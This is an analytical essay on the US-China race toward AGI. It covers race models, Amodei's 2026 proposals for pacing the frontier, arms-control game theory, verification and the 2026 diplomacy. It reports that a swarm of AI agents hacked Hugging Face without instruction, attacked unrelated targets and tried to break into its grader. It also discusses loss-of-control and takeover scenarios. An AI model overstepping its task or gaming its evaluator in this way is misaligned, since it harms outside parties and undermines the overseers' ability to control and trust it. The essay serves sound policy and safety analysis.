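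Suppose two people both see a 60 percent chance of permanent dictatorship if humans keep control of AGI. If one of them is 90 percent sure that humans will keep control, that person's overall estimate for permanent dictatorship is 54 percent. If the other thinks humans have only a 20 percent chance of keeping control, the estimate is 12 percent. Someone like Tegmark can therefore worry less about dictatorship than Amodei does without thinking any better of the CCP.

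Tegmark added that even someone who feared dictatorship far more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan to control it, and that the same goes for China. This is a good reason for both countries to hold back. It is a weaker reason if one of them is certain to go ahead, because the other must then ask whether it would be more careful and whether its care would make a difference.

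### *Racing to the Precipice*

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a simple mathematical model to study how a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
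- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety costs speed.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − *e*. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

The letter *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

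A case with two teams that know each other's capability shows how enmity lowers safety. Suppose team A is ahead of team B by an amount Δ and chooses safety *s*. B can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below A's. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to B, and letting A win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. B has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

A can therefore afford a safety level of Δ / *e*, or complete safety if that number is 1 or more.

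Suppose A's lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so that A chooses a safety level of 0.6. If B lets A win, B's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. B could overtake A by cutting its own safety level to just below 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be slightly less than 0.3, so it doesn't. A wins with a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster.

If enmity rises to 1, B considers A's success as bad as a catastrophe. B then gains nothing from letting A win, however careful A is, so it will overtake A if it can do so with any safety at all. A has to cut its own safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent even though neither team has become less skilled or worse at alignment.

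The table gives the chance of disaster for other leads.

| A's lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

A longer lead makes the winner safer at every level of enmity, which supports the case for a US lead. But doubling the enmity cancels the benefit of doubling the lead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give all teams the same enmity, but in this two-team case only B's matters, because B decides whether to take risks to overtake. If the United States is ahead, its safety depends on how much Beijing fears an American victory. The entente strategy could lengthen the American lead, but its plan to isolate China until it stops competing would also give Beijing more reason to fear one. The offer to share the benefits of AI might reduce that fear if Beijing believed it. American enmity would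 matter more if China took the lead, or if neither country knew which was ahead.

In the model, extra teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when risk-taking counts for more than skill. Surprisingly, information can increase it too. Teams take more risks when they know their own capability, and still more when they also know everyone else's. Without this information, a team can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. If it knows it is slightly behind, it can see exactly how much safety it must give up to win.

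The model simplifies the race to one leader and one moment of choice, and it assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by working more slowly. Tegmark would reject that last assumption. If nobody yet knows how to control AGI, even a very careful team can fail, and a lead is useful only if it lasts until somebody learns how.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei's two essays of late 2026 come closest to a real test of the argument that a lead buys time for safety, because he wants democracies to be ahead, runs one of the leading AI companies, and now wants to slow down.

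Amodei gave two reasons in September. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face that summer without being told to. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to break into the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

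He did not think a slowdown would have made sense in 2023, because researchers could have done little with the time. Studying the alignment of those early models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models in 2026 could deceive, cheat and act on their own, so researchers could learn from them. This is a strong argument for saving a slowdown until late in the race, which Aschenbrenner also recommends.

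The September plan has three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

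Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. Others in the industry had already asked for something like the third step. In July 2026, according to IFP, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added five principles for American legislation:

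1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations test the models, and the government can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Evaluators work inside every frontier company with employee-like access.
4. A company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
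5. The government blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The fifth principle comes closest to what advocates of a lead have promised, because it would stop a company at the dangerous moment. It would also require someone to judge whether a model was safe enough for the company to continue.

Any lab that slows down to use its lead as a safety margin needs good grounds for thinking its next model is safe before it resumes. Without them, it can't tell whether the extra time was enough.

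Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he accepts that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but expects endless disputes over which ones are dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would prefer to limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. A regulator could enforce that limit without deciding whether a particular model was safe.

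### How much time the lead can buy

According to Bauschard, Amodei's rule is that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Suppose the lead is nine months, and American labs cut their pace in half while Chinese labs keep theirs. China draws level after 18 months. By then the American labs have made nine months of progress, which gives them nine extra months for safety work. Stopping completely for nine months would give them the same amount. However they arrange the slowdown, they gain only as much time as their lead.

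Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Under his own rule, even a 12-month lead would allow only a one-year delay, the shortest he hopes for, and using all of it would leave the two countries level.

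Lifland thinks even two years would be far too short. He argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with the safety research, and so probably requires an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible while it tried to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. This fallback is close to Amodei's rule, so in practice they disagree mainly about whether to try for an agreement first.

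A lead may buy more time than this arithmetic implies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that a slower United States would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker American models to learn from. Suppose Chinese labs fell to three-quarters of their normal pace when American labs fell to half. China would then need 36 months to close a nine-month gap, and the Americans would gain 18 months for safety work. Nobody knows how much Chinese labs would actually slow, but the more they rely on copying, the less of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down.

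The US advantage in computing power may allow more time for safety work. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, he thinks the American lab would do research only about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. On this view, the American lab could let its Chinese counterpart catch up, then keep pace with it using less than a third of its own chips and devote the rest to safety and security.

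Parrack's argument depends on export controls holding and on American labs keeping their secrets. He calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or algorithms. The argument also depends on the labs being willing to keep most of their chips out of the race, which would be hard for any company whose American competitors did not do the same.

Gaining a lead by racing also reduces the time to prepare. If the United States doubled a six-month lead by racing, and so reached AGI a year sooner, it would gain six months of margin but lose a year of preparation. Amodei could answer that later months are more useful for preparation than earlier ones, because researchers have better models to study. That may be right, but it favors lengthening the lead by slowing China, through export controls and better security, rather than by going faster.

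### What Anthropic has held back

Anthropic's largest sacrifice so far is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first major stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. The company has also paused some model launches and brought in outside evaluators. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

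A six-week delay is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead, but Lifland's modeling suggests that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Most of the progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's research continues.

The 14-day wait could achieve more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but all are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei says he wants.

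Some readers suspected that the delay was not sincere. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a blatant deception. A third said that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be harder to explain as normal scheduling.

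The third commenter also defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, arguing that if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and only a 60 percent chance when a competitor does, then dropping out makes everyone less safe. The argument is sound if the numbers are right, but every company can make the same calculation with itself as the careful one, and if they all do, none of them stops. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call this problem enmity, and here it arises between American companies.

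Amodei also argues that a lead can start a "Race to the Top", in which the leading company adopts good safety practices, attracts researchers who care about them, and so pushes its competitors to follow. He admits that staying in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is drawing others into both the safety race and the capabilities race, which is not worthwhile if even the best company's practices are "woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent.

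Money is another reason to doubt that companies will use a lead to be more cautious. In September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The company went public on November 19 and raised $81 billion, which Ortutay (2026) describes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* as the largest initial public offering on record. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators will restrain companies by themselves. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't.

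Anthropic has given up part of its lead, then, but only its lead over other American companies. Those companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic waits and OpenAI does not, the United States stays just as far ahead of China and reaches the dangerous moment at almost the same time. A national lead gives a company little room to slow down when its nearest competitor is also American. To use that lead for safety, the American companies would have to slow down together, as Amodei's second step proposes, or the government would have to make them.

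OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 through failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace could avoid such setbacks and might not slow the United States down. If he is right, a company can be quite cautious even in a close race, and the advocates have exaggerated how large a lead it needs.

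## Whether the two countries could agree to hold back

If the United States slows down alone, it gains little more time for safety than the length of its lead. A delay of several years would require China to slow down too. Aschenbrenner calls a treaty to slow both countries "fanciful", and the argument for racing depends on that claim.

### One number apart

Much of the dispute is over whether the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, the two games that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish. The tables show the United States' payoffs in each game, and China's payoffs mirror them.

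A prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US holds back | 10 | 0 |
| US races | 12 | 1 |

A trust dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US holds back | 10 | 0 |
| US races | 2 | 1 |

The tables differ only in the payoff for racing alone. If it is 12, the US does better by racing whatever China does, but if it is 2, racing is better only when China races too. An advocate of racing thinks that being the only country with superintelligence would be better than a world in which nobody has it, while a critic thinks it would be much worse.

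In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back means very little, because each side would break it even if it were sure the other would keep it. An agreement would need penalties large enough to deter cheating, and few penalties could outweigh lasting dominance. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to comply if the other does, so each mainly needs evidence of the other's compliance. The United States should probably race and hope to win if it faces a prisoner's dilemma. If it faces a trust dilemma, racing gives up the best outcome, and announcing a race makes China more likely to race too.

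The numbers in the second table come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which makes the fullest case that superintelligence is a trust dilemma. With those numbers, the United States should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that China will hold back too. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the more dangerous a race is, the less trust an agreement needs, so verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

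That is true only if the danger falls mainly on those who race. If superintelligence brings total dominance, as the paper assumes, being the only country to hold back would also be terrible. Changing the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to −50 raises the required trust from 11 to 86 percent. If a race between the two countries would be nearly as bad, say −45, the required trust falls to 38 percent. The case for an agreement therefore depends heavily on how much better off a country would be in a dangerous race than if it held back alone.

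### *The Manhattan Trap*

Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford, wrote the paper soon after the Commission called for a Manhattan Project. They accept two assumptions that they think any argument for racing needs, and argue that these make racing disastrous. They don't try to show that the advocates are wrong about superintelligence.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. The new weapons would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second assumption is that governments are reasonably rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about survival. A government that didn't understand the technology would have no reason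 to race for it.

From these assumptions they derive three dangers, which a country would have to survive one after another.

**War between great powers.** China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. The first is that China doesn't realize what is at stake, in which case there would be no race to win. The second is that the United States hides the project, but its data centers, power use and missing researchers would give it away. The third is that China expects to win, in which case the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to give it time for safety work. Good security would stop China from keeping pace by stealing the project's work, but it would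 also give China more reason to attack.

The paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but argues that a decisive advantage would make it more likely and worse. A system able to defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it. The speed needed to get so far ahead would make control harder, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later argued too.

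An American victory could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect, because whoever commanded such a system would have as great an advantage over Congress, the courts and the US military as over China. Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become far easier. Even without a coup, democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people, and a secret crash program would give the public no say in who they were.

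These dangers reduce the payoff for racing alone from 12 to 2. Suppose victory is worth 12, mutual restraint is worth 10, and failure at any stage is worth nothing. Racing alone is then better only if the chance of surviving all three dangers exceeds 83 percent. If the dangers are independent and equally serious, that requires about a 94 percent chance of surviving each. Few advocates claim to be that confident about alignment alone.

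This is a strong argument against anyone who expects total dominance and values it only a little more than a safe stalemate. It is weaker against Amodei, whose "robust military superiority" could fall short of total dominance, and weaker still against someone who values victory far more. A person who values victory at 30 instead of 12 should race even with only a 33 percent chance of success.

### Leaders who would rather win

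Katzke and Futerman treat each country as a single actor that wants to survive, but the people who decide whether to race may have more to gain from winning than the public does. The clearest example is the concentration of power, which is a reason for most Americans not to build superintelligence but might be a reason to hurry for a president, general or chief executive who expected to be in command. The public could therefore face a trust dilemma while its leaders faced a prisoner's dilemma.

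Leaders may also fear defeat more than their citizens do. In an example from the paper, the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction would go ahead, because 10 percent is the lower risk.

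An ordinary citizen might think dominance terrible but only a quarter as bad as extinction. If China also had a 10 percent chance of losing control, the expected harm of holding back would equal that of a 6.5 percent chance of extinction. That is less than 10 percent, so the citizen would prefer to hold back. The citizen and the government would therefore disagree about what to do even though they agree on every probability.

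Donald Trump's public statements suggest that he sees the situation as the one shown in the first table. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. Xi Jinping speaks of cooperation and human control, but a country that is behind gives up little by saying such things. Beijing has rejected American appeals to slow down.

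None of this makes agreement impossible, since leaders would die in a nuclear war or an AI takeover like everyone else. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both wanted their own side to prevail, but in 1987 they agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. Still, an agreement has to appeal to the people who sign it, and a proof that it would benefit their countries may not be enough.

### Verification when the product is the frontier

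Advocates of racing often assume that nobody could check whether a country was keeping an agreement. Katzke and Futerman answer with research on why arms control is rare. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that the main obstacle is a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to catch a cheat, but whatever else they see may help them in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that two features of a technology make this conflict better or worse:

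- how easily inspectors can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones
- how deeply it is integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy

Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general does badly on both counts, so they don't expect arms control for AI as a whole. They argue that superintelligence is different. Building it would take the largest data centers, which satellites can see, and no bank or army depends on it because nobody has it yet. Intelligence agencies could watch construction and power use. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could add further checks.

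That picture fits late 2026 badly, though it was reasonable in December 2024, when people imagined the Project as a compound in the desert. The most advanced systems are commercial models, or unreleased models that their developers intend to sell or use to build products. These developers have customers in banking, medicine and the Pentagon. A developer's next model may be an ordinary upgrade or a large step toward superintelligence, and its engineers may not know which until they test it.

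Automated research makes inspection even harder. From the outside, a data center where a million AI agents answer customers' questions looks much like one where a million agents design their successor. Inspectors would have to know what the agents were working on, and even access like METR's at Anthropic might not be enough to find out. Chinese inspectors with the same access would also learn a lot about how to build frontier models, and American inspectors in China would learn which techniques had worked there.

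By the paper's own test, a ban on superintelligence projects is now hard to verify, because frontier AI is neither distinct from civilian AI nor separate from the economy. The two governments could instead limit things that inspectors can count, such as the computing power in a single training run, or the share of a company's chips that it uses for research, as Lifland proposes for American companies. Inspectors would not have to decide what counted as superintelligence, but they would need a good inventory of chips and some way to check how companies use them.

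AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, suggests starting with a dialogue between officials and technical experts. The two countries could then work out methods of verification and perhaps found an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This order makes sense, but it takes time. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, 12 years after the first atomic bomb was built.

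### Cheating, theft and hidden chips

The assumption of a sudden leap also creates a problem for Katzke and Futerman, because if a few months of secret work could make one country dominant, inspectors would have to detect cheating almost immediately. Aschenbrenner raises this objection to treaties. Katzke and Futerman mainly answer that a rational country wouldn't want to cheat, but someone who thinks the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to accept that.

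A better answer is that a small hidden project would probably be slow. Suppose both countries stopped frontier research, but one secretly kept 5 percent of its chips running. By Tadepalli's formula for research speed, that country would progress at about 26 percent of the normal pace if it kept all its researchers at work, and would gain roughly six months of progress in two years. If AI did most of the research, fewer chips would also mean less research labor, and the gain would be little more than one month.

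Gaining six months by cheating would let China catch up with the United States, or let the United States roughly double its lead. That matters, but inspectors would have two years to notice that hundreds of top researchers had stopped publishing. Cheating becomes more dangerous if algorithms keep improving, because each hidden chip can then do more. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that better algorithms, or methods of training across many small sites, could make control harder.

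China could obtain uncounted chips by smuggling them, renting them abroad or making them at home. American officials can trace Nvidia's sales much more easily than Huawei's production. In the United States, a secret project could more easily hide inside a large company's legitimate business.

Theft is a separate problem, because a country can comply with every limit on its own training and still steal the other's best model. An agreement would also leave that model in storage for years, giving thieves more time. Both governments would therefore need much better security whether they raced or not, and the United States would need it most because it has more worth stealing.

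Sceptics also doubt that China would keep its word. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Chinese intrusions fell for a while, but by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. Under the trade deal of January 2020, China bought less than 60 percent of the American exports it had promised to buy over two years. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, called the meeting a "maintenance check" on commitments from an earlier summit and urged Trump to make sure that China carried them out.

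China has its own reasons to distrust the United States, which left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. The United States has also changed its rules on selling chips to China several times, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them.

This record is a good reason not to rely on promises. It is weaker evidence against an agreement that both sides can check, since the hacking pledge had no inspectors and the shortfall in the trade deal was visible in the customs figures. But China kept missing its trade targets even though everyone could see the shortfall, which suggests that checking would not be enough by itself. An AI agreement would also need a planned response to violations, and the obvious one is to resume racing.

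### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming talks as the first between the two countries on AI since Trump returned to office.

The Chinese and US governments both publicly rebuked the most prominent proposal for pacing AI, for nearly opposite reasons. Amodei published his first pacing essay on September 12, less than two weeks before Xi was due in Washington. He called for a slower pace, but he also warned that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting chips. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles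 at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). That same day, Trump called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

The diplomacy went ahead anyway. China's commerce ministry said the countries had held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made his state visit from September 23 to 25. According to the White House fact sheet on the outcome, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries would continue the dialogue, hold another exchange by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

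In the fact sheet, "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, not superintelligence in Bostrom's or Aschenbrenner's sense. According to the fact sheet, the leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese version still uses "AI". The two texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match closely. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that, in a separate understanding, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

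Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and it could be useful in much the same way. If a swarm of American AI agents like the one that hacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an American attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

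A hotline doesn't limit what either country builds. The US and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 but didn't agree to limit their missiles until 1972. Neither Trump nor Xi asked for limits on AI in September. The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump saying before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but he didn't propose how to ensure it.

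On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level talks but that he had nothing to announce, as Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated his call for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

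The Shenzhen meeting did produce one new understanding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in any major military operation, so that AI could not launch one by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The understanding extends a 2024 statement in which Xi and Joe Biden said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also reduce the risk of Brundage's "flash war" if both armed forces observed it. But compliance would be extremely difficult to verify, because the same drone can work with or without a person approving its targets, and a software update can switch it between the two.

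BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the result more ambitiously, as its title shows. It also reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without saying what they meant by it, so the two governments are a long way from a treaty against it.

The year's diplomacy is nonetheless some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the race argument. Both countries cared enough about avoiding accidents to agree on a channel for reporting them, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. But the diplomacy is not yet evidence that either country would give up an advantage, since a country could take every step so far while still racing at full speed.

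### Talking while tightening the controls

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Amodei also recommends seeking China's cooperation while imposing controls. He says that pacing AI worldwide will require that cooperation, and he wants controls that would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

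In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang says it is contradictory for Amodei to ask China to cooperate while trying to slow its development and extend the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, suspects that Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. The article comes from a state newspaper and its experts all take Beijing's side, but that has no bearing on whether Xiang's objection is right.

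In a trust dilemma, the United States can get China to hold back only by convincing it that Americans prefer mutual restraint to victory. A policy of widening the American lead suggests that they prefer victory. It also makes holding back alone riskier for China, which would have further to catch up if the United States cheated, so China would need more trust in the United States to hold back.

Export controls may also make verification harder. They have pushed China to build its own chip industry, and chips from a few foreign suppliers would be easier for inspectors to count than chips from a growing number of Chinese factories that Beijing treats as a matter of national security.

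Bessent's defense is that the two policies are unrelated. He says that competition doesn't affect a rule about humans in military decisions, and that the American lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. History partly supports him, because rival states can cooperate on a shared danger while competing hard in other areas. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, even while the superpowers were negotiating limits on missiles.

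But those limits covered missiles, and the embargo mostly covered other things. An agreement to slow AI down would limit the same capability that the chip controls target. Bessent's separation works for hotlines and rules about human involvement, but much less well for slowing AI down.

A stronger defense is that controls make restraint less risky for the United States. A country with a large lead in computing power loses less if its partner cheats, so it needs less trust to enter an agreement. Controls also give Washington something to offer, because China would have a practical reason to accept inspections if it thought they would get it better chips. And China might be less willing to negotiate if it expected to win a race.

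Export controls give China no reason to agree to anything if they will stay in place however it behaves. To use them as leverage, the US has to offer specific terms, such as access to a certain class of chip in return for inspectors in the data centers that use those chips. Bessent sees the safeguards as separate from the competition, which leaves little room for such a trade. The negotiators may be more open to one. Fudan University notes that trade teams have taken over the AI dialogue and expects it to focus partly on export controls.

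American leverage may also be shrinking. Bessent said China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can buy under license, because it wanted to build up its own suppliers. He thinks those suppliers are many years behind. If he is right, Beijing is giving up a lot for independence and might still accept a good offer. But each year of controls makes the Chinese chip industry larger, so an offer of American chips becomes less valuable.

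Seeking an agreement while tightening controls makes sense only as a bargain, in which the United States says what would lead it to relax them. Amodei's plan leaves the order of events unclear. He wants to widen the lead over three to five years, but he also fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about the swarm, the United States can't wait for the controls to widen its lead before it starts negotiating.

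## Whether one government-run project would be safer

Most supporters of a national project want it in order to beat China, but the idea has some appeal even without a rival. A single lab under public control might be more careful than several companies competing for customers. It would also give a few people an extraordinary amount of power, regardless of what China did.

### Four kinds of government control

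A government can control AI development without owning it. Under nationalization, the government owns the labs. In a forced merger, it makes the leading companies combine, or shuts down all but one, and may leave the remaining company privately owned. Under defense contracting, it is a large customer. Under supervision, it sets safety rules and can stop a company from training or releasing a model.

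| | Owner | Number of frontier labs | Who decides to train the next model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nationalization | The state | One or several | Officials |
| Forced merger | The state or investors | One | The project's managers, under close official direction |
| Defense contracting | Investors | Several | Each company |
| Supervision | Investors | Several | Each company, unless officials object |

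Aschenbrenner's Project is a merger held together by defense contracts, while the Commission's recommendation needs only the contracts.

The government might be able to bring about a merger without buying anything. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets a president allocate essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts for national defense. A president could direct so many chips to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The act's wording seems to allow this, but experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

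### One lab or several

The fullest comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They mostly use "Western" to mean American. They define centralizing as leaving only one project that does pretraining, so strict rules for several labs don't count.

The most obvious benefit of a merger would be to end the race between American companies, which gives each a reason to skimp on testing. Forethought expects a single project to reduce this pressure, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has some benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

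Davidson later became more worried about this race. Commenting on a forum version of the essay, he wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. Anthropic's delay of its next model in 2026 somewhat supports his worry, because the company's American competitors did not have to wait.

One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar made a case for fewer labs that applies even if nobody is racing. Any AGI might be misaligned, and a single misaligned one could be catastrophic, so people should build as few as possible. If each project independently carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, five together carry a 23 percent risk.

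Davidson replied that one lab that solved alignment might be enough to save everyone, because it could share its method or use its own AI to check whether other companies' systems were safe. He would rather have five labs, of which two succeed, than one lab with a two-in-five chance of success. The commenter doubted that companies would give away such valuable secrets, and thought destroying things was generally easier than protecting them. If a misaligned AI can do irreversible damage before an aligned one can stop it, extra labs mostly add risk. Davidson thought this might become true once AI was capable enough to design weapons that could end the world.

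The 23 percent figure overstates the difference because labs that use similar methods would tend to fail together. But the same is true of Davidson's two successes out of five. If the labs all succeed or all fail, having more of them makes little difference either way.

It is much harder to tell how a merger would affect the race with China. Combining the companies' chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to slow down later. But China might combine its own labs in response, and a large government project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. The government might also find it politically difficult to stop the project when it became dangerous, after justifying it as a way to beat China.

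Several readers thought the bureaucracy would be a benefit. One argued that centralizing would greatly slow progress, and pointed to nuclear fusion. By this reader's account, supporters of one large, expensive reactor design won most of the government money for about half a century and crowded out the alternatives. Another reader blamed the delay in fusion on magnets, materials and electronics that didn't exist yet. One of the essay's authors admitted that they had treated slower progress only as a drawback, but didn't want a slowdown that would also make the safety work worse.

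A national project would have difficulty both winning the race and making AI safer, because moving faster leaves less time to prepare, while moving more slowly gives China a better chance of catching up.

### Guarding the secrets

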